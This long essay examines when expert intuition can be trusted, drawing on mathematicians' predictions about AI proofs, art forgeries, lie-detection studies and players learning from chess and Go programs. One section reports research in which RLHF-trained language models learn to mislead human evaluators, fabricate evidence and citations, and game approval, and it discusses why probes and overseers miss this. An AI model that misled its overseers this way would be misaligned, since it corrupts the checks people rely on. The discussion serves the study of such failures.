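The mathematician Terence Tao offers an explanation of why intuition can be poor at one stage of a career and good at another. Students start with loose, informal ideas, then learn to work with precise definitions and proofs, and eventually return to intuition, now supported by rigorous theory. Tao thinks rigour should destroy bad intuitions and sharpen good ones. Experienced mathematicians still make mistakes, but when they need to, they can turn a rough argument into a proof and find where it fails.

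A failed proof, then, gives mathematicians feedback on their intuition, as cutting open a doubtful bird did for the chick sexers. This would also explain what happened to the Italian school. Its geometers had talent and long practice, but once they accepted one another's incomplete proofs, they had fewer ways to find out that they were wrong.

### What specialists expected before the AI proofs of 2026

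AI systems settled a large number of open problems in 2026, so specialists' expectations can be compared with the answers. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. Some puzzles have a solution that satisfies nearly all the rules, while in others every attempt breaks nearly all of them. According to the conjecture, telling these two kinds apart is at least as hard as thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

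Specialists disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. A surprisingly fast algorithm for such puzzles encouraged the doubters in 2010, but a proof of roughly half the conjecture followed in 2018 and strengthened the case for it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of it. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and never doubted it, although many of her colleagues did. She was right, but she found the proof's route bizarre and still suspects that a more natural one exists.

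The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators on other spaces that have no such subspace. But Hilbert space is much more regular, and mathematicians had proved that large classes of operators on it do have one. In 2023 Enflo posted a preprint arguing that all of them do. Anthropic's model Claude produced a counterexample in December 2026. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three proof checkers accepted it and that the formal statement is about Hilbert space. Enflo was wrong despite having as much relevant experience as anyone, though it is hard to say what specialists as a group had expected.

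On several other questions, there was a clearer majority view:

| Question | What most specialists expected | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does randomness give programs with very little memory extra power? | No | No |
| Is the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, much harder to calculate than the determinant? | Yes | Yes |
| Do quantum computers have a large advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data? | No | No |
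| Does the time needed for the logic puzzles called 3-SAT grow exponentially? | Yes | No |
| Can matrix multiplication come arbitrarily close to n² steps? | Yes | No |
| Can a quantum computer efficiently perform any operation if it can consult the right table of yes-or-no answers? | No | Yes |
| Among n points in a plane, must the number of pairs exactly 1 apart grow only slightly faster than n? | Yes | No |

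The majority was right about three of the seven. Three in seven is not a fair estimate of how often specialists are right, because people write more about surprising results, and OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October alone. Several of the expectations come from Aaronson, who had a stake in some of them. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) jokes that people should listen to him more because his conjecture about quantum computers turned out to be true. Paul Erdős posed the question about points in a plane in 1946, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May.

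The wrong answer about 3-SAT affected other work the most, because researchers had derived many results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, from 1999, held that solving a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn however small c is.

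But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Specialists' experience with real puzzles could not have exposed their mistake, just as tables of primes could not expose the mistake about li(x). Their intuition may have been right for every puzzle anyone will ever solve.

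The majority were confident about matrix multiplication with little evidence. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and ω cannot be below 2 because the answer has n² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was exactly 2, though he saw no strong argument for it. OpenAI proved in November that ω is 9/4.

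William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, had relied instead on how the numbers looked. He thought 2.25 was "pretty" enough to be the final answer, whereas the previous record of 2.371177 was too ugly. He was right, but his *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) also describes a case where prettiness misled people. Some had believed that 1.5 was the best possible guarantee for a version of the travelling salesman problem, until researchers improved on it in 2020 by 1 part in 10^36.

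### Predicting when a proof will come

Specialists were much worse at predicting what anyone would be able to prove, and how soon. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch says the only thing that surprised him about one result was that someone had proved it. Another result was a conjecture of Erdős and Turán about arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced sequences such as 5, 11, 17 and 23. He had thought people might prove it for four terms but would not be able to for more, and OpenAI proved it for every length.

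He gives his guesses about Unique Games in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. He writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone could prove 2.25 optimal for matrix multiplication.

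Kahneman and Klein would predict this difference. A mathematician gets frequent feedback about which kinds of statement are true, because she tries to prove them and looks for counterexamples. She gets very little feedback about how long famous problems take to solve, since each is solved only once. The speed of AI progress in 2026 made timing even harder for mathematicians and other forecasters to predict.

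### Why remembered successes mislead

Stories about mathematical intuition mostly come from people who remember it working. Suppose mathematicians form 1,000 strong convictions, 700 right and 300 wrong. If later writers describe one in ten of the right ones but only one in 50 of the wrong ones, readers will hear of 70 successes and 6 failures, and the success rate will look like 92% instead of 70%.

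The story of Hardy has this problem, because nobody kept a list of the strangers whose work he wrongly dismissed or wrongly admired. According to the novelist C. P. Snow, Ramanujan had already written to two other eminent English mathematicians, who sent his work back without comment. If Hardy had done the same, there would probably be no story. Failures can also be overrepresented, as the surprises of 2026 may be, so the only sound remedy is to record people's expectations before the answer is known.

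Gasarch has polled specialists on the most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in P if it can quickly find one. Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The share of respondents who believed this rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

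In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson says he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96% after the proof about the permanent. His odds went from about 32:1 to 19:1, and then to 24:1, so he evidently treated both results as fairly weak evidence about the question.

### How near is a proof that P ≠ NP?

Aaronson and Fortnow agree that P ≠ NP, but they disagree sharply about when anyone will prove it. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that a proof was not far off. AI had just proved that matrix multiplication needs more than about n² steps, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The proof about the permanent, which researchers had long seen as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, had come a day earlier.

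Fortnow disagreed eight days later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. His example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To prove that no fast method exists, a mathematician would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including every possible neural network. He thinks nobody has a good approach to this, and says that giving the problem to language models is like setting cavemen to work on a Moon landing.

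A reader replied that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. The reply is fair, because before November 2026 specialists also saw no way to prove that 2.25 was optimal for matrix multiplication. The lack of a visible approach has recently been a poor guide to what AI can prove. Fortnow had admitted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs so soon, and that he had given up predicting what it would prove next. He made an exception for the P versus NP problem, which he thought needed techniques that AI would not invent on its own.

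When specialists have misjudged timing recently, they have mostly expected too little progress, which favours Aaronson. But his feeling has no track record either, and P ≠ NP may be much harder than the problems AI has solved so far. Both men have at least published their predictions before anyone knows the answer.

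## Whether intuition holds against people who set out to deceive it

Tables of prime numbers misled mathematicians, but nobody had arranged the numbers to deceive them. A forger, by contrast, learns which features persuade experts that a picture is genuine, and paints those features.

Suppose an expert trusts a certain kind of brushwork, which appears in 95% of genuine works and 5% of fakes. Seeing it multiplies the odds that a work is genuine by 95/5, or 19. Now suppose dealers show her 1,000 works, half of them fake:

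| | Genuine works with the brushwork | Fakes with the brushwork | Share of works with the brushwork that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgers copy it | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| After forgers put it in 95% of fakes | 475 | 475 | 50% |

In the second row the multiplier is 95/95, or 1, so the brushwork is no evidence either way. But she sees exactly what she has always seen, and she still feels 95% sure. An honest hard case often gives an expert some reason to hesitate, because the familiar cues are missing or in conflict, but a good fake has all of them.

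An expert who can't say what she responds to tells forgers less about what to imitate than one who publishes a checklist. But this protection is limited, because a forger can study the paintings she learned from, or offer her several fakes and see which she accepts.

### A Vermeer made to fit a theory

Some scholars suspected that Vermeer had visited Italy and learned from Caravaggio, according to DailyArt Magazine. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren forged the evidence they lacked. He based *The Supper at Emmaus* on Caravaggio's treatment of the subject to fit the art history of the day, according to the art dealers Simon Dickinson. The painting seemed to connect Vermeer's early and late work. *Van Meegeren’s Fake Vermeers* (2010) reports that he used a real seventeenth-century canvas and bound his pigments with bakelite, which hardened when he heated it and made the surface look like that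 of an old painting.

In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family showed the picture to Abraham Bredius, who was 83 and one of the leading authorities on Vermeer. According to Essential Vermeer, Bredius soon announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine* and called the picture Vermeer's masterpiece. A Rotterdam museum bought it. Van Meegeren confessed to forgery only after the war, as his defence when the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a painting to Hermann Göring.

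X-rays and pigment analysis had also given satisfactory results at the time, so the case does not show that Bredius should have trusted science instead. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* reports that analysts did not find pigments in the painting from long after Vermeer's time until much later.

Bredius's reasoning wasn't foolish either. When scholars predict that a certain kind of painting existed and one turns up, the discovery normally supports both the theory and the painting's authenticity. But Van Meegeren could read the prediction too, and a match is weak evidence when somebody could have made the painting to fit the theory.

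### Experts as a filter for forgeries

In 2006 a forgery by Wolfgang Beltracchi, *Red Picture with Horses*, sold for 2.8 million euros as a 1914 painting by Heinrich Campendonk. That was a record for Campendonk's work, according to the Goethe-Institut's *A Manual for Deceiving the Experts*. Beltracchi liked to recreate works that had disappeared, so nobody could compare his version with the original.

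According to an account from TH Köln, a university in Cologne, Beltracchi's middlemen showed experts a picture, and if an expert was not convinced, they took it back and tried again with another. The experts' doubts therefore did little to stop him, and their approval helped sell the fakes they failed to recognise. For example, The Art Newspaper (2011) reported that Werner Spies, a specialist in Max Ernst, confirmed a fake Ernst as genuine, and that it sold for $1.1 million in November 2009.

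By then laboratory tests had shown that the Campendonk was a forgery. In March 2008 the Doerner Institute found titanium white in it, a pigment not yet in use in 1914, and the scientist Nicholas Eastaugh confirmed the finding that summer. Artdaily's *Swiss-Based Gallery, Artvera’s Gallery, Helps Crack Artwork Forgery Ring in Germany* (2010) reports that a third investigator showed that the gallery labels on the back were forged. According to Michalska's *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi* (2012), Beltracchi had checked his paints for the pigment, but his analysis missed it. So the test worked partly because he made a mistake, and a more careful forger could have passed it.

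Some of his other mistakes could be detected without a laboratory. He had drilled the woodworm holes, and he had left the edges of the canvas unprimed, although Campendonk used fully primed canvas. He had failed to copy these valid cues, but the specialists evidently gave more weight to the picture's style, which he had copied well.

### The Getty kouros

A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing nude youth. The J. Paul Getty Museum bought one in 1985 that is either about 2,500 years old or a modern fake. Colby College's *Getty Kouros* describes how some art historians felt that it didn't "look right" when the museum first displayed it. It seemed too fresh to them, and something about the fingernails seemed odd. But a geologist found that the marble came from an ancient Greek quarry and had a surface layer that takes hundreds or thousands of years to form naturally.

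The geological evidence later weakened when researchers found that potato mould could produce such a layer in a couple of months. The documents about the statue's earlier owners also turned out to be unreliable. In 1992 the Getty took the statue to Athens, where 19 scientists and connoisseurs failed to agree, according to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros*. The Art Newspaper (1992) reported that none of the Greek scholars at the meeting thought it was genuine and that most of the others were uneasy.

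Nobody knows whether the sceptics were right about the kouros, though popular accounts sometimes treat it as a victory for intuition over science. By 1992, some of the sceptics could also have heard about the documents, which would have given them other grounds for suspicion. Museum staff had spent six years looking for a flaw that would prove the statue a fake and had not found one. "You can't prove authenticity; you can prove a forgery," one of the scientists said in the Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy*. The museum labelled the statue as either Greek or a modern forgery for decades and had moved it into storage by 2018, according to Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018).

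### Connoisseurs before a jury

A further problem is that people who rely on a connoisseur can't see what the connoisseur sees. A New York jury faced this problem in 1929. Harry and Andrée Hahn owned a picture they believed was Leonardo's own version of *La Belle Ferronnière*, a portrait in the Louvre. According to The Art Newspaper (2009), the dealer Joseph Duveen said it wasn't by Leonardo without having seen it. Andrée Hahn sued him for $500,000, claiming he had cost her a $250,000 sale.

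Almost all the European experts who gave evidence denied that the picture was by Leonardo, but the Hahns' lawyers seriously damaged their testimony, according to Caltech's account. X-rays were easier for the court to follow, though Duveen himself did not believe in such methods. The X-rays revealed corrections in the Louvre version, which suggest a painter working out his composition, and the Getty notes that anyone could see them without a connoisseur's eye.

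The jury could not agree after 21 days of trial and 14 hours of deliberation. The jurors complained that the experts had given them only "an exotic vocabulary and a distrust for connoisseurs", according to Art History News' *When judges decide attributions*. Duveen had argued that an attribution is purely a matter of opinion. The judge disagreed and ordered a new trial, and Duveen settled for $60,000.

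The picture has since sold at auction as the work of a follower of Leonardo, so the experts were probably right. The auction house presumably relied on connoisseurs too, so the sale is weaker confirmation than a pigment test would be. The jurors still could make little use of the experts' judgement, because they had no record of how often each expert had been right and could not follow the experts' reasons.

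### How well people detect lies

These cases are memorable partly because the experts were famous and the sums were large, so they don't show how often deception succeeds. Researchers can measure that in experiments where they ask some people to lie and others to tell the truth, then ask a third group to judge who is lying.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. That is a d′ of about 0.2, far below the 1.16 that radiologists scored after seeing a mammogram for half a second. When a judge calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is one rise by a factor of only 47/39, or 1.2.

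In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies were no better at detecting them than people without such experience who judged the same statements. The difference in accuracy was close to zero and slightly favoured the amateurs. Liars who had time to prepare were a little harder to catch.

Confidence also did not predict accuracy in detecting lies. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) found an average correlation of 0.04 between the two across 18 samples, which is indistinguishable from zero. People were more confident when they judged a statement to be true, whether or not it was.

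*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that the behaviour that makes people suspect a lie largely matches the behaviour that accompanies lying, but that the real signs are weak. People say they watch for a lack of eye contact, yet it has little effect on their judgements. Their intuitions are therefore better than the rules they state, as the recognition view would predict, though both are poor.

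Later research suggests that people can do better. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023) reports nine studies in which people who judged intuitively did no better than chance, but those told to consider only how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, by Zickfeld and Elbæk, reports that in the last study, people who judged detail alone by an explicit rule were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who considered several cues. Computers can also find useful cues. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* reports that an algorithm trained on written statements was 67% accurate, compared with 46% for human judges. But liars in these experiments presumably didn't know that anyone would score how detailed their statements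 were. If they knew, they could add more detail, so it would help judges to check whether the details were true.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data and questions what can be concluded from experiments in which half the statements are lies. Suppose only one statement in ten is a lie, and judges recognise truths and lies at the same rates as before. They will be right 60% of the time, which looks like an improvement, but only 12% of the statements they call lies will be lies. Most of an overseer's suspicions would likewise be wrong if she checked mostly honest work.

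### Models trained on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people tend to approve of wrong answers that have some persuasive feature, this training rewards that feature.

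Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. A model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and it also wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. Ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run the code. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

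Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, rewarded by a model of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
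| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators took slightly longer over the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazy. But their usual methods had stopped working. They tended to start by looking for common mistakes, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

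The study's set-up was far from ordinary, though it became a standard example of how ordinary training can teach a model to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the story at all. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not reward it for doing so, so it could only learn to persuade.

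Chandna and his colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team said that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that it had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check.

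The second part of this reply has some merit, because an overseer of a superhuman system may often be unable to check its answers. But such a system would usually have the information that this model lacked. The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when training rewards only persuasion, though they provide little evidence about how often normal training has this effect.

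Other experiments have since found similar effects, mostly without human judges. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models competed for the approval of simulated audiences. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, but a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and, in a test about shopping advice, increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

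Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models to act as prosecutors in old London criminal trials. Another AI model played the juror, and the prosecutors were rewarded almost entirely for how far they moved the juror towards conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count fabricated claims. When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, these rose during training from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

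Citations are a cue that many readers trust. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication after this training but, on average, not before it. A simple evaluator that scored only surface features of the citations rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that the training reward is to blame, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something.

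### Deceit without a deceiver

Van Meegeren knew that his Vermeer was fake, but a model trained on approval can mislead an overseer without detecting that its answers are wrong, because selection can have the same effect as intent. Suppose again that 5% of wrong answers happen to have the feature an overseer trusts, and that a system drafts 60 wrong answers to a question and passes on the one she would find most convincing. The chance that at least one of the 60 has the feature is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. So the feature is as common among the wrong answers she sees as it was among the forgers' fakes, even though nobody copied it.

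To find out which of the two was happening in their trials, Wei and colleagues asked the models directly whether claims they had fabricated were true facts about the case. Sometimes a model recognised that its claim was false, which the researchers count as deception, and sometimes it accepted the claim as true. As training went on, the fabrications became easier to recognise, but the models became worse at recognising them. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Telling the model which methods were acceptable, showing it some honest examples and penalising the dishonest methods worked better.

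The difference between deceit and selection matters for catching false answers, because a method that looks for signs of lying may miss unintended errors. Wen and colleagues tested the kind of internal probe that had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, the probe did little better than guessing. The faults in their training set-up limit this result too, but a probe for lying may find nothing in a model that doesn't represent its answer as false.

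Selection favours only features that affect which answers survive, so a check that plays no part in training or in choosing answers can keep much of its value. A forger can anticipate such a check, as Beltracchi did when he tested his paint for titanium white before any laboratory had examined the picture.

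## Whether people can acquire the intuitions of a stronger system

The chick sexers learned their skill from human teachers, but an overseer who wanted the intuitions of a superhuman system would have to learn them from the system itself.

Chess and Go players have been trying for years to acquire the intuitions of programs that are stronger than the best people at both games. Professionals study with these programs regularly, and the result of a game shows who played better.

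### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The network uses them to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search then explores the promising moves further. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. A position's score for that concept is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight.

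To find a familiar concept, researchers can collect positions that have it and positions that don't. They can't do this for an idea that nobody has thought of, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices. They took the line of play it preferred in a position and a worse line from the same search, and looked for weights that scored the preferred line higher at every step t:

v · z(preferred line, t) > v · z(worse line, t)

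Here v is the list of weights and z is the list of activations. They looked for a sparse v, in which most weights are zero. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred line and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the worse one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would be enough, since they give the preferred line a weighted sum of 0.9 and the worse one 0.1. Many other weights would also work, but these make it obvious which activation matters.

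Each candidate concept then had to pass two filters:

- **Teachability.** The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed the concept. They kept the concept if this student then did better at choosing the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind.
- **Novelty.** They compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games. They kept the concept if it was easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games.

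Passing both filters doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept or that it is new to them. A person may be unable to learn a concept that one network can learn from another. And an idea may be rare in human games because it seldom comes up or is hard to carry out, even though grandmasters know it.

### Four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles. They then studied example positions together with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The last column of this table gives the number of puzzles that best fits each percentage:

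| Grandmaster | Before | After | Probable number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

The four grandmasters together therefore solved only about 11 more puzzles than before, and the fourth grandmaster solved just one more. If studying the examples had no effect, and each player was as likely to get worse as to get better, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving.

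The first grandmaster's result is harder to put down to luck. If the two sets were equally hard and studying made no difference, the chance that all five right answers would fall in the second set is:

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.019

That is about one in 54, though this player also had the most striking result of the four.

But the puzzles before and after the lesson were different, and no control group of grandmasters solved both sets without the lesson, so nobody knows whether the sets were equally hard. The players may also have learned something much simpler than the concepts. After seeing a few of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could guess that the answers would tend to be strange and stop choosing the natural move. A second control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

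Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero causes another problem. Grandmasters got no credit for finding a different move that was just as good, but could get full credit for guessing AlphaZero's move without understanding why it was good. Some moves may also be best only for a player who can follow them up as well as AlphaZero can. So the test doesn't show that the four would win more games. It also couldn't show whether they had become better at noticing AlphaZero's mistakes, because the scoring counted all of AlphaZero's moves as correct.

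In the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues conclude that grandmasters can learn knowledge unique to the machine. I think this is probably true, but four players are too few to show how much people can learn or how often this teaching works. It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned an intuition. They were given only examples, but they may have put the ideas into words themselves. The researchers could have tested this by asking the grandmasters what they based each answer on, as Dienes and Scott asked participants who were judging letter strings.

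### What Go professionals learned

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, by four games to one. Within about a year, professionals could study with strong programs of their own.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. If the preferred move gave a 54% chance and the actual move gave 51%, the player had given up three percentage points.

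The quality of professional play had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after superhuman programs appeared. Players also started to use more sequences of moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. The study had no control group either, but because the improvement was so sudden after decades of little change, AI very likely contributed to it.

The main objection is that the gains lie in the first 60 moves, while a game can last well over 200. The opening is the easiest part to memorise because every game starts from the same empty board. A professional could improve there without acquiring new judgement, much as the sugar factory managers seem to have done.

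According to the essayist Henrik Karlsson, Shin and colleagues attributed about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from AI, and the rest to moves that differed from the AI's choice. This is some evidence that players did more than copy, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since a player who has memorised a good start may reach simpler positions where good moves are easier to find.

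### A teacher that does not explain

Some professionals describe learning an intuition from AI. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, an MIT Technology Review article that Matovic (2026) shared on a chess forum, a top player, Kim, says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". She and other leading players don't understand all of AI's moves. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind those moves.

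Kim's description closely matches conscious judgement knowledge without conscious structural knowledge. But someone would have to test her intuition on positions she could not have memorised to find out whether it has improved.

It isn't clear who benefits most from this kind of teacher. The same article reports that AI has narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. It has also helped female players, who used to have less access to good training. But Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap because the top players make better use of it, according to the *Seoul Shinmun* (2026). Both claims could be true, since openings are easy to copy, but learning more than openings from AI may take skill in asking it good questions.

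In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who describes how he tests his ideas with KataGo, a free program that many players study with. Morse starts with a theory, for example that a certain move would improve his score by half a point, and enters the move. If KataGo's estimate falls by three points instead, he tries to work out why and revises his theory. He says weaker players too often treat KataGo as an answer sheet, looking up the right move before they have formed a question, and become far too confident that they know what is right.

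Morse's method gives him better feedback than all but a few experts in any field have ever had. Unlike a college admissions officer, he can find out how good his rejected options were, because KataGo scores those moves as easily as the one he chose. It takes seconds and is usually far more accurate than any person could be.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took a two-stone handicap, so he placed two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo also got only half a point for moving second, when about 7.5 points would be fair in an even game. Morse estimates that these advantages were worth about 18.5 points to Shin.

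Shin lost the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat a top version of KataGo in an official game (Cheon Byeong-hyeok, *Segye Ilbo*, 2026). He won the third by 11.5 points. So he gave up about 14 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third.

Morse calls the third result absurdly good. In casual games at the same handicap, he says, professionals lose to another strong program, FineArt, about 90% of the time. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three with this probability:

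3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The comparison with casual games overstates Shin's performance, however, because players in those games have only a minute for each move. KataGo was also not using its mode for handicap games, which makes it play more aggressively, and it did not calculate during Shin's turns.

Nobody knows how well Shin would have played if he had never studied with AI. Morse considers him the strongest human player in history, and he might have been exceptional anyway. In the second game, he also got through a very complicated corner sequence because he had memorised KataGo's answers to it, which shows that he learned from AI but not that he acquired its intuitions.

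The match still answers part of the objection about the first 60 moves, because Shin had to keep his lead throughout a long game. He told Kim Eun-young of the *Busan Ilbo* (2026) that he had become sure of winning before the hundredth move, because he didn't expect the territories to change shape much. His judgement about the whole board was right, and he could give at least part of the reason for it.

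Morse's explanation of what separates Shin from KataGo is more discouraging. He thinks Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves in all three games, although most people assume that calculation is a computer's strength. But Shin might find two completely different lines that each seemed to leave him seven or eight points ahead, and have no reliable way to tell which was better. KataGo's network can evaluate such positions very accurately without playing out every move, and nobody knows exactly how it combines the information.

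If Morse is right, KataGo's main advantage is its equivalent of intuition, and years of study have not let the best human player catch up with it. This is one commentator's opinion about three games, but it fits Nam's view that top players haven't found the principles behind AI's moves. Shin's judgement may well have improved a great deal through studying with AI, even if KataGo's is still better. Shin told the *Busan Ilbo* that an even game is still too hard for a human, though preparing for the match had convinced him that the gap can be narrowed. He thinks players should try to understand AI rather than imitate it.

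So almost ideal feedback seems to have brought Go players closer to the machines without letting them catch up. An overseer would usually have much worse feedback, because she couldn't rely on the system she was checking to grade her judgments.

### Turning a network's knowledge into words

People can also learn from a stronger system by having researchers work out what it responds to and describe it. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can often tell from such a photograph whether the eye belongs to a man or a woman, and ophthalmologists could not. The researchers proceeded as follows:

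1. They trained a network to classify the photographs by sex.
2. They looked at images that showed which parts of a photograph influenced the network, and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes.
3. They measured all 14 on new photographs, and nine of them held up.
4. They measured those nine on another new set, and five held up again.

The male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered a larger share of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

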